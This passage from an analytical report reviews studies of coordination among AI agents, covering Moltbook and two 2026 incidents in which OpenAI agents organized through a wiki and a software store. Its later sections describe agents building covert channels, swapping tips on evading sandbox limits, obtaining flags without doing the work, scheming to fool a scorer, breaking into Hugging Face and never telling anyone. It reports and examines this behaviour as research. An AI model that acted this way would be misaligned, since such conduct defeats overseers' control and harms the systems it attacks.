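| Crustafarianism, the lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
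| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li counted a theme as human-seeded if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share of posts more than halved. The manifestos qualified only because their share fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. The share for "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, but Li made an exception because the phrase appears in SKILL.md.

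Li stresses that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence about who started them. Li could classify only four of the six first authors, and only 15.3% of all classified authors count as autonomous. If four classified authors were picked at random, there would be a 51% chance that none was autonomous.

The falling shares are hard to interpret too, because the population of agents was changing. Between the two versions of the study, 37,130 new authors appeared. Promotional posts grew from 20% to 28% of the total after the restart, while casual social posts fell by about 60%. Most themes from the first week would have lost share under these changes, whoever had started them.

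The searches were also loose. Any post containing "existence" counted as being about consciousness, and any post containing "humans are" counted as hostile to humanity, so a post saying that humans are welcome would have counted as hostile. The earliest match also may not be the source of later posts, since SKILL.md could have led many agents to the subject of consciousness independently.

Li's earliest match for the consciousness theme is a 28 January post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it too sophisticated for an "untrained system" and more like careful human writing, but a leading language model could easily have written such a post by then. The post appears to be by an agent called Dominus, whose timing Lewis examined. That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software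 was sending the comments, rather than a person typing each one. Lewis believes that such timing rules out a human puppeteer, but an operator could still have told Dominus what to talk about.

The style of the Crustafarian founding post, which announced that 63 seats for prophets remained, is no better as evidence. Li saw human humor in its absurdity, but language models can also write absurd posts, sometimes without being asked to. The best evidence that people were behind famous posts still comes from checking individual cases, such as the three viral screenshots in Kahn's article.

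### A comment farm

Li's strongest case of human control concerns four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which together wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those in the first dataset. Of their comments with a usable time, 99.8% came on 5 February. At least two of the accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds. They concentrated on new posts with few votes, commenting about 12 minutes after a post appeared on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. In the days after 5 February, their share of comments fell to 0.5%.

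The four accounts commented on the same posts within seconds of one another and stopped together, which unrelated agents would be very unlikely to do. A shared script is by far the most likely explanation, and Li concludes that one person ran it. The accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is some evidence against a single operator, but a script can easily rotate between prompts.

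The figure of 32.4% may overstate the four accounts' share of all comments, because it is based on the 405,707 comments in Li's first dataset. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a peak of 2.2 million comments in a single day between 4 and 6 February. Li says agents posted 3.86 million comments over the fourteen days. The four accounts produced about 3.4% of that total, which is still a lot for four accounts.

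The farm's operator coordinated its accounts. Nothing indicates that MilkMan noticed what WinWard was doing and adjusted to it. Because one operator was in charge, free riding was not an obstacle, so the farm is evidence of what people can do with fleets of agents. It also complicates the CoV method, because Li treats clockwork posting as a sign of autonomy, yet here mechanical timing is the best sign that a person was in charge. In both cases, the timing shows that a program was running. Li also needed the accounts' shared targets and working hours to connect them to one operator.

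Account records are less helpful. Li found that 31% of the first 22,020 agents shared a base name with at least two others, including 167 variants of "coalition_node", which suggests that some operators created agents in batches. But Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 owner accounts on X and found only eight with more than one agent. The owners may have been separate people, but one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the accounts examined had a default picture and no biography.

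### What a human origin leaves open

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation on social media, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, the institute concluded that attribution between people and AI was "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence posts through several channels that the site's design did not block. Li objects that the institute gave up on a problem that better methods could solve. The comment farm partly supports Li, since a large and careless operation leaves traces. For an ordinary agent's posts, the institute's conclusion still holds. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), based on 61 days of data, also treats the ambiguity as built into Moltbook and a reason for caution about claims of emergent behavior.

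Even if Li is right about all four themes and people started every one, agents might still be able to carry a theme on. In Granovetter's crowd, likewise, one person can start a riot and others can keep it going.

Li argues that human influence fades quickly among agents. In conversations started by human-influenced authors, Li estimated that the effect halved every 0.58 steps down a chain of replies, compared with 0.72 steps in conversations started by autonomous authors. But Li calculated these half-lives from text length, which fell from an average of 119 words in opening posts by human-influenced authors to 16 words in replies two levels down, and a short reply can still take up an idea. Li also measured only 267 conversations that went deep enough, and relied on the same doubtful use of timing to classify authors as human-influenced or autonomous.

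Themes can also persist outside reply chains. Li's count of posts and comments about consciousness rose from 9,955 in the first version to 14,783 in the second, so thousands more appeared even after the theme's share had dropped. People may have written some of these, and the loose keywords inflate both totals.

A clearer example comes from AI-Noon, the agent that taught Eudaemon_0 to worry about sincerity. According to Lewis, its operators were a Muslim household in Singapore, and its setup included Sufi teachings. On 29 January, AI-Noon explained isnād, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check before accepting a report about the Prophet. Eudaemon_0 used the idea to check who had written and reviewed a skill. Another agent then applied it to its own memory files, asking how it could know that nobody had tampered with them. By 8 February, 4,618 posts and comments by other authors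 contained the word "isnād", and more than two thirds of them named neither AI-Noon nor Eudaemon_0.

People had supplied the religious background, but they seem unlikely to have dictated thousands of posts applying it to computer security. Eudaemon_0 contributed heavily to the spread, writing 6,224 comments in eleven days. It was building a security tool for its operator, who stood to gain from attention to the subject. Lewis's figures count uses of a word. They show that agents can pick up an idea with a human origin, change its purpose and pass it on, but not whether any agent turned down a skill because nobody could vouch for its author.

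## Platform-wide measurements of coordination on Moltbook

The spread of "isnād" shows that agents can pass an idea along, but not that they can get something done together. Several research teams collected much of what agents posted in Moltbook's first weeks. Their datasets allow a harder test that doesn't depend on who started a topic. If agents were working together, some threads should contain results that a single agent would have struggled to produce.

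### Group work on technical problems

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for collaboration among 90,704 agents active between 28 January and 20 February. They examined 60,045 threads on technical subjects. A thread counted as collaborative if it included at least three agents, five comments and one technical keyword, and lasted at least 30 minutes. Only 164 threads qualified, about one in 366.

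That is very few, given that three agents making unrelated remarks could qualify. But the 30-minute minimum may have excluded some real exchanges, because agents can reply almost immediately. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that when a post received any comment, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds.

Yee and Koh gave each collaborative thread a quality score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of four parts. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a success.

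| Part of the score | Weight | What it measures | Average in 11 successes | Average in 153 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.30 | Whether the thread produced code | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Comments | 0.30 | Length and emotional tone, as a stand-in for substance | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Tests | 0.20 | Whether the code came with tests | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Syntax | 0.20 | Whether the code is valid Python | 0.73 | 0.08 |
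| Total | 1.00 | | 0.68 | 0.15 |

The success rate was 11 in 164, or 6.7%. But 70% of the score depends on code, so a thread without any can score at most 0.30 and automatically fails. If three agents worked out that an expired key was causing a login error and explained in words how to replace it, the thread would be scored as a failure even though they had solved the problem. A thread can also be scored as a success when its code parses but does the wrong thing, because nobody ran the code.

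Yee and Koh matched each collaborative thread with up to five single-agent technical threads of similar length from the same category of submolt. The group threads did worse, with a Cohen's d of −0.88. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything beyond 0.8 large. Yee and Koh describe an ordinary two-sample test, but the t-statistic they report, −11.21, is almost exactly −0.88 multiplied by √164. That fits a test that compares each group thread with its own baseline, so this d may not be comparable with effect sizes from other studies.

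The larger problem, which Yee and Koh acknowledge, is that group threads may have dealt with harder tasks. Nobody needs to add to a ten-line script that works, but a bug that nobody can fix may keep twenty agents busy for hours. Group threads would then score lower even if every additional agent had helped. Matching by submolt does little to correct this, because submolts rarely kept to their subjects. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of submolts with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic, and that posts in the chess submolt covered every topic except chess.

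The single-agent threads are also unusual. Each matched a group thread in length because one agent kept commenting under its own post, which few agents on Moltbook did. Those that did may have been publishing code in installments.

Among the 164 group threads, successful ones had 21.0 participants on average and unsuccessful ones 9.4, which Yee and Koh take as a possible sign that collaboration needs a critical mass. A simpler explanation is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who posts code, even if its members ignore one another. If each participant independently had a 5% chance of posting code, a thread with 21 agents would contain some code 66% of the time and a thread with nine agents 37% of the time.

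One way to control for task difficulty is to ask the forum and a single model the same questions. *Superminds Test* (2026) did this and found that Moltbook's agents reached the right answer jointly 0.14% of the time, compared with 0.19% for their individual answers. Both rates were roughly a hundred times lower than the rate for a single model working alone. The main reason was that 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Because the agents mostly did not try to answer, the result shows little about how well they would have done if they had tried.

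Moltbook's agents therefore seldom worked on problems together in public. Yee and Koh's comparison does not show that working together made the agents worse at solving problems.

### Whether agents influenced one another

Coordination also requires agents to change what they do in response to others. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards, as people do. They compared each agent's activity before and after its most upvoted post. Among the agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, about 60% of posts came after the most upvoted one, compared with about 35% among agents with less karma. Of 9,214 agents with a usable self-description, 71% wrote posts that matched it less closely after their most upvoted post than before.

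Neither result shows that upvotes changed the agents. If an agent's most popular post fell at a random point in its history, about half of its posts would come afterwards. Agents in the same study also generally drifted away from their self-descriptions during their first week, so some drift would be expected after any given post. Spam may have added to the measured drift. More than half of all posts in the dataset were machine-readable claims for a token called mbc-20, and most of those appeared on 9 February. Unless Feng and colleagues excluded these claims from this test, an agent that had its most popular post in the first week and then started claiming tokens would seem to have changed its personality.

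*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* made a more careful comparison. It divided each agent's posts into batches of ten, picked out the three best-rated and three worst-rated in each batch, and checked whether the next ten posts were closer in meaning to the best-rated ones. They were not, and randomly shuffling the ratings barely changed the result. A second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on, and the result was much the same when that post was replaced with random ones from the same day.

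These tests could have missed some influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" posts in a batch must often have had the same score. The tests also needed agents that had written dozens of posts by 8 February, and many accounts that busy were probably running scripts. Averaging 20 posts also hides small borrowings. If Eudaemon_0 had picked up one idea and used it mostly in comments, its average post would hardly have changed. The tests are still better evidence about influence than *MoltNet* because they used random comparisons, and in them, neither votes nor conversations noticeably changed what busy agents wrote about.

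Agents on Moltbook had little conversation that could influence them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the connections between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* also tested whether agents shared any memory of who was influential on the forum. The researchers published 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, five drew comments that named any user or post, and only one drew valid recommendations, which disagreed with each other. The study concludes that the society lacks a "shared social memory." Such a memory would help with collective action, because agents could learn whose calls to action others had answered and who had kept their promises. Each OpenClaw agent keeps its own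 notes. The test is weak evidence about memory, though, because most of the posts got no comments, as was true of most posts on Moltbook. Laboratory experiments, in which researchers choose what agents remember, are better suited to the question.

### Complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues also used the flood of token claims to look for norms. On 9 February agents published 356,389 posts claiming mbc-20 tokens, 96% of that day's total. In submolts unrelated to tokens, they found 886 posts discussing the scheme in ordinary language and classified 305 of them as complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also came from 30 submolts that the spam had not reached. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents actively enforce norms, even across community boundaries.

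Zerhoudi and colleagues, using a larger dataset, found no evidence of agents enforcing norms. Their disagreement with Feng and colleagues is partly about what counts as enforcement. Agents did object to spam, but a complaint enforces a rule only if the offender loses something or stops, and Feng and colleagues don't report that either happened to any spammer. Agents could have used downvotes, which take almost no effort, but posts received only about six downvotes for every thousand upvotes. Agents also have an incentive to free ride, since everyone on the forum benefits when one agent makes the effort to drive out spam.

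There were hints of stronger coordination. Jiang and colleagues noticed that a post daring agents to run a command on their computers was among the ten most downvoted of Moltbook's first days. It had 100 downvotes, few for a site with thousands of active agents, but the agents who downvoted it were at least marking a risk for others.

### Many agents moving at once

The token rush is the best example on Moltbook of thousands of accounts doing the same thing quickly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes token minting as a case of rewards producing large-scale coordination without any stable social structure. The coordination was weak, consisting only in the fact that a token is worth having if others want it too. Each account collected tokens for itself and had nothing to gain from free riding, so this was hardly collective action. It is also unclear from the posts how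 many operators had told their agents to join in.

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, searched for smaller bursts. They defined a coordination episode as a set number of different agents acting on the same post or comment within minutes of one another, soon after it appeared. In a month of data on 11,874 agents, 98.33% of episodes lasted less than a day. Posts with coordinated engagement received about six times as much interaction in their first five days as similar posts without it. They also appeared about 3.4 times as often in the researchers' snapshots of the site's feeds.

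The definition accounts for part of these results. Episodes had to begin early in a post's life, which favors short ones, and a post that qualifies because several agents engaged with it early will have more early engagement. More importantly, agents can arrive together without adjusting to one another. If ten agents wake at about the same time and the feed shows them all the same popular post, their comments form an episode. A fleet run by one operator can also produce one. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that their labels are not ground truth and describe the link with visibility as an association. Investigators can therefore use *MoltGraph* to find suspicious bursts, but not to identify which ones involved agents cooperating.

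Agents also changed their behavior together when Moltbook changed its instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's files to identify six such changes and compared activity before and after each. Around 1 March, Moltbook began instructing agents, in the checklist they download, not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. Advice outside the checklist had much less effect. The site had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but only 4.4% of comments had upvotes when Moltbook made voting a step in the checklist. The share then rose to 4.8%.

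These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and other things were changing at the same time. For example, new agents' average number of first-day actions dropped from 32.9 to 4.0 after the site introduced limits on 8 February. The token rush peaked the next day and probably brought in many accounts that posted claims and never commented. Still, the drop in March closely matched the instructions in the new text. The agents had all read the same file, but an observer who saw only their posts might have thought they had agreed to show restraint.

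### Shared ideology as a shortcut

Jiang and colleagues give a reason to take the manifestos and mock religions seriously as a means of coordination. If each of 1,000 agents had to settle terms with every other, they would need 499,500 separate conversations. A shared creed replaces this bargaining with a simple test that each agent can apply alone, such as whether somebody is loyal. In Olson's terms, each agent then gives up less by contributing. If agents expect fellow believers to act, the creed may also make them willing to join earlier, as though their thresholds had fallen.

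The evidence comes from the timing of posts on 31 January. Just after 06:00 UTC, "A Message from Shellraiser" set out a hierarchy and a series of missions, and a rival, KingMolt, claimed the throne within minutes. At 15:13, a post titled "$SHIPYARD – We Did Not Come Here to Obey" called for agents to mobilize. Jiang and colleagues classed 35 posts as toxic in that hour and 3,987 in the next. They suggest that agents first establish a common identity and then use it to direct attention and action.

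One account may explain much of the surge. An agent called Hackerclaw wrote the 4,535 nearly identical posts described above, which used slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". The dataset contains only 4,634 toxic posts, and 86% of them appeared in that hour. This looks much more like a script than many agents responding to a call, although the study does not give the hour of Hackerclaw's posts.

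Votes are also a poor sign of support. Shellraiser's message had 316,857 upvotes when only 12,684 agents had ever created a post or a submolt. $SHIPYARD and $SHELLRAISER were also the names of cryptocurrencies, so somebody stood to make money from the enthusiasm. The mechanism Jiang and colleagues describe is plausible, and people have long used creeds this way. But the study's data, which end on 31 January, contain no case of an agent giving something up because of a creed.

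### Why human-like power laws prove little

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* reports that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow statistical patterns familiar from human groups. Many of these are power laws, in which the number of items of size *k* is proportional to *k* raised to the power −α, so a few items are huge and most are tiny. Yee and Koh also found a power law, with α = 2.57, in 10,323 phrases and other items that spread between agents. With this exponent, an item twice as large is about six times as rare.

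Very simple copying can produce this. Suppose each new post introduces a new phrase with probability ε, and otherwise repeats the phrase in a randomly chosen earlier post. After *t* posts, a phrase with *k* uses has a chance of (1 − ε)*k*/*t* of appearing in the next one, so common phrases gain uses fastest. A phrase introduced in post number *s* then grows roughly as (*t*/*s*)^(1 − ε). Since new phrases arrive at a steady rate, the sizes follow a power law with

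α = 1 + 1/(1 − ε).

The imaginary agents in this example have no understanding or goals. If 36% of their posts introduce a new phrase, α is about 2.56, almost exactly what Yee and Koh measured.

Limited attention can have a similar effect. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a model by Weng and colleagues in which each person has a set of contacts, a screen of incoming messages and a memory. Because people can see and remember only a few messages, some messages become enormously popular even if none is better than the rest. An agent that reads one batch of posts per visit has similarly limited attention.

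A real movement could produce the same curve, because agents that joined when they saw others joining would also favor whatever was already popular. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for either side. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also notes that short chains of contacts link Moltbook's agents, as they do people, but that a network can have such chains with almost no sustained exchange.

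Yee and Koh's analysis of how phrases spread bears on Granovetter's thresholds. One of their models finds that agents became more likely to adopt a phrase after their first few exposures to it. The other finds that each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. These results are hard to reconcile, and repeating a phrase requires no sacrifice from an agent, so they are weak evidence about when agents would join in something that does. Only six of the 10,323 items were changes in behavior rather than wording or skills, too few to analyze, though Yee and Koh think their method may have missed others.

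### What public posts leave out

All of these studies rely mainly on what agents did in public on one site. Without the agents' prompts, researchers can't tell whether agents persuaded one another or had similar instructions. If 500 agents endorse a strike on the same day, they may have read each other's arguments, or their operators may have written the strike into their personality files. Li's classification of authors by timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

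The public data also omits which model each agent uses, as Yee and Koh point out. If a company updated its model and thousands of agents sounded more alike the next day, they would appear to be converging on a common style. With that information, researchers could check whether agents on other models had changed as well.

Agents' behavior outside Moltbook may matter most, but the public datasets don't record it. A thread that produced no code could still have helped an agent repair its operator's server, and code from a successful thread may never have been used. The datasets also leave out private messages, of which Wiz found thousands. Researchers can't see the agents' other work, so they can't tell whether any agent neglected its own task to help another. The lack of visible cooperation is therefore good evidence about public conversation on Moltbook but much weaker evidence about the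 same agents' behavior off the site.

Moltbook also gave its agents no task that required them to work together. Simon, a researcher at Microsoft Security, suggests that this is why their society looked hollow, and that agents organize when they face a hard task with something at stake. But a shared task is not enough by itself. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of problems that agents can solve only by pooling information. Groups of 50 or more agents communicated actively but failed all of its hardest tasks. Moltbook can't show whether a shared task would have made a difference.

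## Two 2026 cases in which agents organized on channels they were not given

In two incidents between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI had hard tasks but no permitted way to contact one another, so they found their own channels. In the wiki incident, they left messages on a dormant programming site. In the cache incident, about 1,200 agents organized through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined a July attack on Hugging Face. No human directed the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Across the two incidents, agents broke into computers at OpenAI and other companies, tried to get past security checks and falsified some of their own records.

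### Messages on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a roughly 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Simon notes that it had received only about twenty edits in the previous decade. In May, OpenAI agents doing timed research tasks on the web began using it to exchange answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers that includes Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August.

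The researchers had to infer who had written them. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from a Microsoft computing service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI issued a public statement about the incident the day after the story appeared.

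Counts of the activity differ. Simon gives about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages. The dataset the researchers published is smaller, with 14,666 edits under 3,103 names, made between 11 May and 2 July, according to TechSpot. These figures don't show how many agents took part, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

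The agents coordinated most clearly in response to the site's moderator, who first noticed the posts on 2 June. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. On 19 June, an agent observed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and told others to look for a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The backup was useful only if other agents knew where to find it, so the agents had to adjust to one another as well as to the moderator.

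Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the messages, told Reuters that the greatest danger from AI may come from "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI". The wiki alone is weak evidence for this. Posting an answer takes an agent little effort, so free riding is hardly an obstacle. Simon found no documented division of roles on the wiki and no case of an agent risking its own task for others. The researchers also don't have the agents' reasoning behind the posts, and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

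Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the Nightingale Collective had found agents, apparently also OpenAI's, exchanging messages on several websites besides the wiki.

### How the July agents found one another

From 7 July, OpenAI tested its models by launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but they all downloaded software from the same store, where they could see traces of one another's downloads.

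*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that agents wrote before acting, and a copy of the main message board.

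These records largely establish who wrote the messages, which timing data could not do for Moltbook. The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. The investigators also knew the original instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified flaw.

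The organizing began when one agent asked for help. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing the flaw affected could reveal the flag. It noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names, so late on 8 July it created one whose name asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agent, which came to call itself PHASEONE10841, apparently didn't realize that it had inspired the others. It thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. This was partly true of the wider incident, since agents had set up a different board in the same store about five hours earlier. Other agents had left messages in the store from 12 May, one day after the first edits in the wiki dataset, until early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the store and erased them. New agents began leaving messages less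 than a day after the restart. The channel therefore did not depend on one unusual agent or on surviving messages, although the models shared a training history.

### A shared obstacle that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues learned that OpenAI had not implemented this check.

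Because of this mistake, agents with different tasks all wanted a way to fool the imagined scorer, and a method that worked for one would probably work for all. The mistake also led some agents to think they had little left to lose. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find that moment in its transcript and fail the agent no matter what it did later.

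Simon compares the belief to a rumor. Agents repeated it to one another, and agreement grew although none of them had seen the check take place. They could correct other errors. For example, when their virtual machines began restarting unexpectedly, one theory blamed a memory shortage, but it lost support after agents reported that their machines had restarted without one. The belief about the scorer was harder to test because an agent shut down once it submitted its answer and could not return to say whether it had passed.

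### From a request for help to a division of labor

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task found the board. It had a much larger budget, so it could work longer, and it named itself PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI wanted removed.) It asked the first agent, PHASEONE10841, for its notes and offered to give credit. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a compressed file of findings, which meant the project could continue after PHASEONE10841 stopped.

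PHASEONE[big] saw too much duplicated effort on the board and decided to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Nobody had appointed it, and Simon cautions that the evidence does not show that it held a stable rank or could enforce a command.

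Most of the traffic was less organized than this. The investigators' software could sort about 70,300 messages from 7 to 13 July by type. About 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and only 5% were classed as coordination.

Claims about how well the agents worked together also call for caution. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They warn that the summaries may exaggerate the coordination, and they could not rule out that the analyzing agents had deliberately deceived them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning. The message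 counts and quoted exchanges are therefore firmer evidence than the judgments about sophistication and motive.

#### Holds and vetoes

The agents developed a few words for managing what they shared. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "VETO" to block a proposal, and "owner" for whoever was in charge of a file or a piece of work.

In one case, a file that belonged to an agent labeled B disappeared, and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only B was supposed to write there. D looked for a precedent, found that another agent had once waited and then acted, and announced a countdown. No one vetoed it, so D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and said it would leave the file alone. This counts as full coordination because each agent adjusted to the other.

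The same rules sometimes failed to restrain agents. Another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to pause. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that a peer was blocking a shared queue and would not stop. The agents could not punish such behavior, so the rules worked only when agents chose to follow them.

#### Mailboxes and signatures

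Agents invented personal mailboxes twice. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder for messages addressed to it and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same idea because the main list had grown too long to read easily. The investigators believe it had not seen the first mailbox. The first clear case of copying they found came about eight hours later, when an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and decided to adopt "this new convention". By the end of 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes.

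From the transcripts, the investigators found that some agents had come up with the idea independently and others had copied it. Someone who saw only the final total might conclude that the idea had spread from a single source.

The board let anyone post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began adding digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent apparently acted on a signature without checking it.

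That was well under 1% of the traffic, and it started after most of the agents had stopped running, so signatures can't explain how the attack succeeded. They are more interesting because the convention outlasted the agents that invented it. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and copied the practice from the messages the first group had left.

### Why so many agents joined the attack

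The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack. After one of them showed that it could access private files, participation rose to over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period.

A jump like this resembles the riot in Granovetter's crowd. But news of the breakthrough also gave every agent a better reason to join, which could have caused the same jump even if no agent cared how many others were involved. The number of participants did seem to matter to at least one agent, which recognized that the attack was outside its task but then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

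The 90% figure also applies only to agents that had found the board and were still using it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared on the board.

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
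| A solution to its task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications, and what an agent writes may not reflect why it acts. If the table is roughly right, most agents joined because they expected it to help with their own tasks. The attack was still collective action, because information about the scorer would have helped all the agents, and together they achieved things that a single agent probably could not have.

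The investigators saw little sign of agents trying to free ride, though Olson's argument would predict it here. An agent could have waited for others to find the information and then read it on the board. Instead, many took up an open part of the project without considering whether it would help them. These agents do not seem to have weighed their own share of the benefit against the effort at all.

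### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents went further and risked their own assigned tasks to gain something for other agents. The group often needed to know what would happen if an agent tried something that might crash its run, so PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to look for volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left.

In an early case, an agent called 53927 accepted a request to run such a test and promised to report the result, but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning that nobody should repeat the test. Agent 53927's transcript ends right after the attempt.

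Not all volunteers came forward freely. KAM1196A promised to run a test, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, pointing out that KAM1196A was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead out of "continuity and fairness".

The poisoned agents thought they were giving up very little. Suppose an agent believes it has a 2% chance of passing, and a test has a 50% chance of ending its run. Taking the test lowers its chance of passing by one percentage point. If the result raises the chances of 300 other agents by one point each, the group gains 300 points in total. An agent called EARLY[big], which had a lot of budget left, reasoned similarly and decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

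Having little to lose explains why agents agreed readily, but not why they agreed at all. An agent whose run ends receives no share of the benefit, so even a small loss should deter an agent that cares only about its own task. Some wrote that they were being altruistic. Others may have treated a peer's request much like a user's instruction. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it lacked permission for an action on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization. Such obedience could lead an agent to put itself at risk even if it had no concern for the group.

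Because the agents had a false belief about scoring, they gave up more through these acts than they realized. A poisoned agent with a working flag could have submitted it and passed, but lost that chance if it crashed its run instead.

Agents did not always put the group first. Agent 49903, the first to propose leaving behind a script to report on the scoring, deleted its own script minutes before it submitted because it had decided that the information was not worth the risk to its task.

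### Refusals and the lack of any warning to people

A few agents refused to join the attack or limited what they did in it. Wijk and colleagues describe one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another that kept using stolen access but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that some agents "walked away" from the board and that some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

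Objections occasionally changed what others did. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email, and the first complied.

Neither investigation counted the refusals. More than 90% of the 533 active agents joined the attack, so at most about 53 did not, and some of those may have been busy with other work rather than refusing. The investigators also found that agents often recognized that their actions were out of bounds, but that ethical doubts rarely had much effect on what they did.

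No agent reported the activity to a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. The second reason is partly valid, because these agents were not in conversation with anyone. But they had spent days trying to get around other obstacles, and the investigators saw none of them look for a way to alert anyone. Some treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there instead.

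The attack faded after many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at once around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Dissent had little to do with the attack's decline.

### Conditions that favored cooperation

About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, both from the same company. They had different tasks, budgets and histories on the board, but they were still much more alike than agents on Moltbook.

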